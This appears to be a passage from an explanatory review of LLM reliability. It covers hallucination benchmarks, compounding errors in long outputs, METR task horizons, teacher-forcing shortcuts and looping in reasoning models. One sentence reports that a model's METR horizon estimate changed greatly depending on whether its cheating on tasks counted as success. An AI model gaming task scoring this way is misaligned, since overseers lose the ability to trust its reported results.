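Hallucination rates have not fallen steadily. OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and both hallucinated more than the older o1 on two of the company's own tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA consists of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. The table shows the figures from the system card (OpenAI, 2025).

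| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI describes its hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. The rate and the accuracy never add up to more than 100%, so the rate is probably a share of all questions, unlike the one in AA-Omniscience. If so, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. From o1 to o3, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 12 percentage points and the share answered incorrectly rose by 17.

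The two newer models did worse for different reasons. OpenAI had expected the result for o4-mini, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. But o3 had more knowledge than o1, and OpenAI attributes its result to making more claims overall, both true and false. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, o1 would score 31 on PersonQA and o3 would score 26, so o3's extra attempts would have lost more points than they gained.

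OpenAI said it needed more research to find the cause. One possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers, which almost eliminated abstentions in Wei and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it trained o1 similarly, so that alone cannot explain why the two models differ.

The increase didn't last, as GPT-5-mini's much lower error rate on SimpleQA shows. Such changes are what one would expect if the rate depends heavily on choices in post-training. They don't support the idea that hallucination must get worse as models reason more, or that each new generation will fix it automatically.

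The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis found a strong correlation between a model's size and its accuracy, but not between its size and its hallucination rate. Making a model bigger gives it more facts, while how often it guesses instead of declining to answer seems to depend on other things.

### Long answers with sources

Most hallucination tests ask for a short answer, whereas people often ask for an explanation with references and then follow up. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test such conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. To save money, the team scored only 500 conversations per model: all 200 on programming and 100 in each of the other areas.

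Outside programming, the prompt requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge takes up to five claims from each reply, searches the web for their sources and reads the text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or if the source does not support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA and wrote that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

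Under this definition, a true claim with the wrong citation is also a hallucination, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims are false. For programming, where models rarely cite anything, the judge marks a whole reply as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call.

Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims. It agreed with the students' shared verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. This level of agreement is high enough to trust large differences between models, but not differences of two or three points. The check covered only research questions.

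The table shows the average rate over the four areas, without web search.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% |

On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 by 11 to 13 points, and within each family the larger models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience when that test launched, but the third highest of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested on HalluHard. AA-Omniscience gives a model credit for declining to answer, which Haiku did often. HalluHard requires detailed claims with sources and counts only the claims a model makes, so a model with little knowledge has few ways to do well.

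Reasoning reduced hallucinations in some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low reasoning, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, and so have more chances to make a false claim.

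### The effect of web search

Web search roughly halved the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning improved less, from 53.8% to 38.2%. Fan and colleagues tested only these two models both with and without search. They left out Gemini because their judge could not open the links it returned.

The averages combine some subjects with very different results. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate on medical guidelines fell from 85.6% to 29.2%, but its rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2's rate on programming fell by about half, from 32.2% to 15.8%, but its rate on legal questions rose slightly.

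For research questions, Fan and colleagues separated wrong references from content that the source does not support.

| Model | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Search reduced invented references by about four fifths in both models, while unsupported content fell by 65% for Claude and by only 30% for GPT-5.2. In percentage points, unsupported content fell by at least as much as invented references, because it was much more common before search. Most of the remaining errors cite a real source that does not support the claim. These are harder for users to catch than invented titles, because the link works and they have to read the paper to find the problem.

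Some of the errors come from the models' tools, which could not open PDFs from the links the models found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models often cited papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which tended to cite encyclopedic pages. Fan and colleagues think this difference likely explains why Claude made fewer unsupported claims. If they are right, better access to documents would remove some of these errors without changing the network.

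Search is much easier for short questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That is close to the highest achievable score, because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong. A search engine can usually find a birthday or a place name on a single page. It helps less when the answer is in a table deep inside a document, or when the model has to combine several sources.

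A model also needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that expands the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for that and find nothing useful.

All the models in HalluHard date from 2025, before the large drops in hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in 2026. Those drops don't show that newer models would do equally well on HalluHard, because declining to answer is a poor response to someone who wants an explanation with references. The model would have to leave out only the details it is unsure of. When models had to cite sources, hallucination rates on HalluHard tended to rise over the three turns, partly because the models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first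 turn came up again later. In programming, the rates fell as the follow-up questions became narrower.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see when models decline to answer questions they can't answer correctly. They wrote 350 short questions, some about invented papers and artworks and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined to answer questions about invented works but tended to give wrong answers about obscure real ones. The researchers hypothesize that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one leaves enough to prompt a guess. A test built only on invented names would therefore overstate how reliably a model declines to answer when it lacks the information.

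## Whether errors must build up in long outputs

The models in HalluHard sometimes repeated wrong references from earlier in the conversation. LeCun argues more generally that any model that writes one token at a time will go wrong if it writes for long enough. He presented this argument in 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In September 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land, he told a seminar at New York University that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

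### LeCun's formula

In LeCun's argument, each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a 0.005% chance. The probability halves about every 693 tokens. To have an even chance of getting 10,000 tokens right, a model could make only about one error per 14,400 tokens.

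Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its three assumptions: that $e$ is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

The first assumption matters less than it seems. When error rates are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum, so concentrating the same total risk in a few difficult tokens changes little. The decline is slower only if the error rate falls as the text gets longer.

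The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model never errs on nine topics out of ten and has an error rate of 0.01 per token on the tenth. Its average error rate is 0.001, which would leave 37% of its 1,000-token answers correct if errors were independent. Instead, about 90% are correct, and the figure is still 90% at 10,000 tokens, because the errors are all in answers on the tenth topic.

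### When a model can recover

Now suppose that a text that has gone off track has a probability $r$ of getting back on track at each token. In the long run, the text leaves the track as often as it returns. If $a$ is the share of time on track, then $a e = (1-a) r$, which gives

$$a = \frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$, the model is on track about 98% of the time. It reaches this level within about 100 tokens and stays there however long the text gets.

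| Recovery rate $r$ | Average length of a detour | Long-run share on track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never ends | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 tokens | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 tokens | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 tokens | 91% |
| 0.05 | 20 tokens | 98% |

Miranda proposes using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test whether a model of this kind fits real systems better than LeCun's formula does. If Lean rejects a step, the LLM can go back and try another. Miranda reports no results from this test, so the recovery rates in the table are only illustrations.

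LeCun could reply that, by definition, a text that has left the set of correct answers cannot return. But if a text with a corrected slip still counts as correct, the slip never took it outside the set, and $e$ should include only fatal mistakes. It may then be far smaller than the rate of all mistakes. The formula doesn't specify how many mistakes are fatal.

A final answer can be correct despite an early mistake if the model detects the mistake and can still revise whatever depends on it. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might first write 398 in its working, check this by adding 340 and 68, and then answer 408. If it had had to give the answer before the working, the user would have received 398. Similarly, a programming assistant can rewrite a faulty line, because only the finished program has to work.

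Recovery doesn't help when every part of the output has to be right. A reader may copy a single dose from a list of 50 drug doses, so an error in the first matters even if the rest are right. Recovery also doesn't help when a mistake has effects outside the text, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. In these cases LeCun's formula remains a reasonable approximation, although $e$ may be small.

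The redesign LeCun favours draws on energy-based models, which can score a whole output at once instead of choosing one token after another. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), a draft essay, explains that turning scores into probabilities takes far more computation when a model scores whole sequences. An autoregressive model adds up one term for each token in the vocabulary at every step, while a whole-sequence model would need one term for every possible sequence. For a ten-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the autoregressive model needs a million terms and the whole-sequence model would need $10^{50}$. A program can still use the raw scores to accept or reject finished outputs, but a checker such as Lean can already do this for an ordinary LLM.

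### Errors that lead to more errors

Models can also do worse than LeCun's formula predicts if one error makes the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any working.

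Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect first turns. The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

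Models may become less accurate over a long task because they handle long inputs badly, whatever the inputs contain, or because their earlier mistakes lead to new ones. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

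Accuracy also fell in three larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, as the share of errors in their history rose. These models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, so length alone was no longer a problem for them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors lead to more errors because models learn to predict the most likely continuation, and a record full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, so developers would not want to remove it altogether.

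Models that reason before answering behaved differently. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their previous answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by making the model approach each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, because models without a thinking mode also did better when given only the most recent turns.

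A model can avoid self-conditioning without recovering from its mistake. If it adds 12 correctly to a wrong total, the new total is also wrong, and so is every later one unless the model recalculates. In terms of the two-state model, the experiment shows that thinking keeps $e$ from rising after a mistake, but it does not measure $r$.

The researchers tried to help models recover from errors by telling them to check their previous total on every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used up the space available for the conversation, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

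Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' annotated records of failed agents for cases in which an agent kept building on its own mistakes. They estimate that these cases make up about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Some of these agents repeatedly reworded the same search. The estimates are rough because it is often a matter of judgement whether a step was wrong or what caused it.

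### What training changes

Pretraining gives a model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the model always continues text that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt that corrects a mistake gets a higher reward than one that leaves it in, which should make the model more likely to backtrack.

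Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to Ranzato and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on language models in 2015 to deal with a similar problem at the level of single tokens. They also cite Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Ma and colleagues (2025), who trained LLMs to correct themselves.

The paper's own results show that training can make a large difference. In another version of the task, a model received many words at once and had to give only the final sum. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it had to answer directly. R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 when it reasoned first. Both models share an architecture and write one token at a time, so neither feature can explain why V3 failed so early. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, because R1 also benefits from writing out each step.

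The researchers then looked for the longest sum that each leading model of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rate per addition that would produce this result if errors were independent and any single error made the final answer wrong.

| Model | Additions | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
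| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

If a model writes several tokens for each addition, its rate of fatal errors per token is lower still. But the prompt contained all the numbers to be added, and a calculator would do the job better. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success at this task is necessary for reliable long work but far from sufficient.

They also turn LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $s$ is

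$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a 50% success rate, raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model can complete from 69 to 693. That improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. So even if LeCun's three assumptions held, the formula would set no fixed limit on length, because it doesn't rule out reducing $e$.

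### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how long a task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert takes to do the task, not the model's working time or the number of tokens it writes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

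METR tests each model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the same curve is 80%. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column gives ratios calculated from those values.

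| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though METR had enlarged its set of tasks in between. Both models are autoregressive, so writing one token at a time did not prevent the later model from completing longer tasks.

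The growth doesn't show whether models have become better at recovering or simply make fewer mistakes. Miranda favours the second explanation. He hypothesises that companies have used more data, computing power and post-training to lower the error rate enough for models to complete the tasks people need. His evidence, which he calls circumstantial, is that in 2022 a person had to watch over almost every step, whereas agents now routinely complete many steps alone, even though the kind of architecture hasn't changed.

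The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Metavert reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

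METR's tasks may also make recovery unusually easy. They are self-contained, and a computer can score the result, so an agent can often run its code, see that something is broken and fix it. An agent that drafts a contract or plans a project has no such test to run. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

If mistakes were fatal and struck at a constant rate, there would be a fixed ratio between the two horizons. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, made this proposal in May 2025. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, and the ratio between the horizons is

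$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. METR's first estimates of its time horizon, on the older set of tasks, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, so the 80% horizon was 0.09 times the 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

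Some of this gap came from how METR fitted its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake, corrected in March 2026, that made all the curves too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. METR had also moved to a larger set of tasks. The estimated 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is now almost the same as before, but the estimated 80% horizon has risen from 27 to 49 minutes, which raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.09 to 0.17.

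Occasional failures on very easy tasks lower the 80% horizon too. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Errors in estimated task lengths also tend to lower the 80% horizon.

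Even so, a constant failure rate probably isn't the right model. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. Its probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms, $\lambda$ sets the overall time scale, and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes. A value of 1 means that the rate is constant, and a value below 1 means that it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found $k$ to be below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6.

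A $k$ of 0.6 predicts a ratio of $0.32^{1/0.6}$, or about 0.15, close to the current figure for Opus 4.5. Ord accepted the analysis and withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because he had expected an unusually low $k$ from its horizons, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. He suggested that noise might be the cause, and METR's later correction makes this more plausible.

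A falling failure rate can result from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't recover from mistakes. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 20 hours and the other half one hour, with a constant failure rate in each group. The combined 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% horizon about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The rate appears to fall because the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly the easy kind.

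METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at a task of that length had the same independent chance of failing, far fewer tasks would have the same result every time. So for many tasks, the outcome depends more on whether the model can do the task at all than on chance errors along the way.

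The comparison with people is similarly unclear. Hamilton estimates that $k$ is about 0.37 for humans, so their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks than that of an agent with the same 50% horizon. Ord had earlier suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, but he also pointed out that the human data combine people of different abilities, which would lower $k$ even if nobody corrected anything.

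Across generations of models, $k$ has hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement has come from changes in $\lambda$, which lower the failure rate by the same factor at every point in a task. This fits Miranda's hypothesis that newer models improve mainly by making fewer mistakes, although better recovery from mistakes could also lower the failure rate throughout.

The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes, whereas a Weibull curve with a $k$ of 0.6 implies about 31 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The data do not show which curve is right. A model that can often finish a day's work may therefore be too unreliable to do even short tasks unsupervised.

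### Training on correct prefixes

LeCun's formula assumes that a model predicts each token well and fails only because small chances of error add up. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that a model can also fail to learn the right prediction. The paper attributes this to *teacher-forcing*, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token from the correct tokens before it rather than from its own output.

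They demonstrate the problem with a graph shaped like a star, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the central node and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write out the path to the goal. For example, the graph might contain two paths from node 7:

- 7 → 12 → 40 → 5
- 7 → 33 → 8 → 21

If the goal is 21, the correct answer is 7, 33, 8, 21. A person could easily solve this by starting at 21 and tracing the connections backwards.

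During training, the model sees the correct beginning of the answer. To predict 8 after "7, 33", it only has to find the connection that starts at 33. It can predict every later node the same way, without planning a route. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from its trainer.

The shortcut doesn't work for the first node after the centre, because 7 connects to both 12 and 33. To choose between them, the model has to trace the path back from the goal. But by this time the model can predict all the other nodes with the shortcut, so they no longer train it to trace backwards. It can learn to do so only from whether its first choice was right, which depends on getting every step of the backward search right at once. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the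 model would have to find one combination among 100,000, with no credit for getting four steps right.

The researchers trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape and size they found the right path only about as often as random guessing would, or about 20% of the time with five paths. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models used the shortcut they had learned and followed that path to its end almost perfectly in most settings, whether or not it led to the goal.

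In this failure, the model goes wrong at the first choice and then usually makes no further mistakes, so errors do not build up. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can correct the mistakes a model makes while carrying out a good plan it has learned, but cannot produce a plan it never learned. On their own task, a program could reject wrong paths and let the model guess again, which would take five attempts on average with five paths. But a problem with ten such choices in a row would take nearly ten million attempts on average if the program could check only the final result.

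Changing what the models learned to predict solved the problem in some cases. Reversing the answers, so that the model started at the goal and worked back to the centre, allowed even models trained from scratch to learn the task. Each node then has only one possible predecessor, so the model never has to choose between paths.

The other change was *teacherless* training. The researchers replaced the correct beginning of the answer with placeholder tokens, which removed the shortcut because the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On some of the easier graphs, the models learned the task and solved new examples. In one of these cases, they learned the later nodes first, as one would expect if they were working backwards from the goal. In most cases, however, the task became so hard that the models could not learn even the training examples.

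A later paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), also notes that teacherless training did not work consistently, but treats its partial success as further evidence that teacher-forcing causes the failure. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the star-graph failure with the build-up of errors. A model that has not learned the crucial early choice is likely to get it wrong when it generates text by itself, and must then continue from a kind of mistake it never saw in training.

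The effect on ordinary text is less certain. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a conflict using the backstory it has just read, without learning that the author had to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. They present this as a conjecture because it is hard to test. The reversed answers suggest that a model that reasons before it answers could avoid the problem by tracing the path backwards in its working and then writing it out forwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan also cite research showing that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps.

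The same transformers learned the task once the researchers reversed the answers, so the failure is not a limit of the architecture. Strictly speaking, it is not a limit of the objective either, because a model that planned ahead and always chose the right first node would have a lower cross-entropy loss than one that guessed. Training did not produce such a model, so the limit is practical. More examples of the same kind may not remove it, since the shortcut works equally well on all of them.

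## Why models fall into repetitive loops

A model that starts looping almost never recovers, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. The chance of recovery can be high after an ordinary mistake. Researchers noticed looping in small models years before ChatGPT and found ways to reduce it, but it returned when developers began training models to reason at length.

### Repetition before reasoning models

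*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) brought the fault to wide attention by showing that models of the time wrote bland, repetitive text when the software always looked for the most probable continuation. The paper proposed *nucleus sampling*, also called *top-p*, as a remedy. The software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and draws one at random from that group.

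Welleck and colleagues changed the training instead. Cross-entropy loss has no special penalty for repetition, and their *unlikelihood training* (2020) adds one:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \hat{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \,\in\, C_t} \log\big(1 - \hat{p}(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $C_t$ is the set of tokens that have already appeared (excluding $x_t$), and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty for "cat" is $0.69\alpha$, but if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is only $0.05\alpha$.

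In 2023, Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data, in experiments that Vera Zúñiga (2026) summarises in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Li's team sorted text by how repetitive it was and trained copies of GPT-2 on the different portions. The more repetitive a model's training text was, the more repetitive its output. To test whether the training text caused the repetition, they made the models ignore some repeated words during training. They concluded that several earlier remedies all work because they penalise repetition in the data.

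Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) write in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved the example answers used in post-training. They study the return of looping in reasoning models.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model attempted every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per attempt. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They used this strict definition because a looser one, with 10 tokens and 10 repeats, mostly caught harmless reuse of long mathematical expressions.

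All nine models looped under greedy decoding.

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, the smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models were trained on text written by QwQ-32B, and the smaller one looped in 30% of its responses, compared with only 4% for QwQ-32B. A model that had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than QwQ-32B does, so Pipis and colleagues blame errors in learning.

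Models also tend to loop more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then looped on sentences announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

Ordinary chat versions of the same models looped much less. Written-out reasoning contains many steps that return to an earlier point, such as restating the problem, checking a result or starting again. Pipis and colleagues think these steps give a model more chances to loop.

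### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose at some point in its reasoning, a teacher model takes the next logical step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Restating is easy for a student model to learn because it looks much the same in every problem. The next logical step depends on the problem, and a weak student may not be able to tell which of several possible steps is right.

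Pipis and colleagues work out what such a student learns. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability of restating, let $n$ be the number of candidates for the right step, and assume that each is right equally often. If the student gives restating a probability of $q_0$ and the candidates $q_1$ to $q_n$, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -p \ln q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i$$

The loss is lowest when $q_0 = p$ and every $q_i = (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, restating keeps its probability of 0.3, and each candidate gets $0.7/5 = 0.14$.

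The student still gives a total probability of 0.7 to moving forward, but divides it among five options. Each gets 0.14, which is less than the restatement gets, so greedy decoding picks the restatement. The student then faces the same choice and restates again. With two candidates, each would get 0.35 and the student would move on, although it might choose the wrong one. With three or more, it would restate.

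To see whether this happens in a trained network, Pipis and colleagues used the star graphs of Bachmann and Nagarajan, in which a model finds it hard to learn which path from the centre leads to the goal. They trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on walks that moved towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 at each step and otherwise went back to the start. On graphs with five paths, the model under greedy decoding kept moving between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter, so that the right one was easier to learn, the looping disappeared. (These are corrected figures. A software error affected the graph experiments in an earlier version of the paper, but not the tests on existing models.)

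One AIME problem randomly groups the letters A to L into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The smaller OpenThinker3 model counted the possible pairings correctly, then restated the alphabetical-order rule until it ran out of tokens. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had the student and teacher models each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. This fits the theory, but it is only one example, and nobody can list all the steps available to a real model as they can on a graph.

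### Making the same mistake again

Models can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another experiment, Pipis and colleagues trained the transformer on walks that followed a randomly chosen one of the five paths to its end and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by about 0.05 in either direction, and it tended to favour the same path on every visit. Under greedy decoding, it took its most-used path nearly 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

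The model's preference for certain paths must already have been part of what it had learned. The path it ranked second was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never takes that path, so the model couldn't have been copying an earlier choice. Self-conditioning, the tendency Sinha and colleagues found for models to repeat what is already in their history, is an obvious explanation for loops, but it doesn't explain this consistency in the second-ranked path.

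The small OpenThinker3 model did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum, ran into a contradiction, started over, and left out the same digit several more times.

Changing the training data removed this kind of loop on the graphs. When the example walks were slightly less likely to repeat a path, the trained model never repeated one under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. A developer could apply the same idea to distillation by preferring teacher texts that show a new approach after a failure.

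### What a higher temperature does

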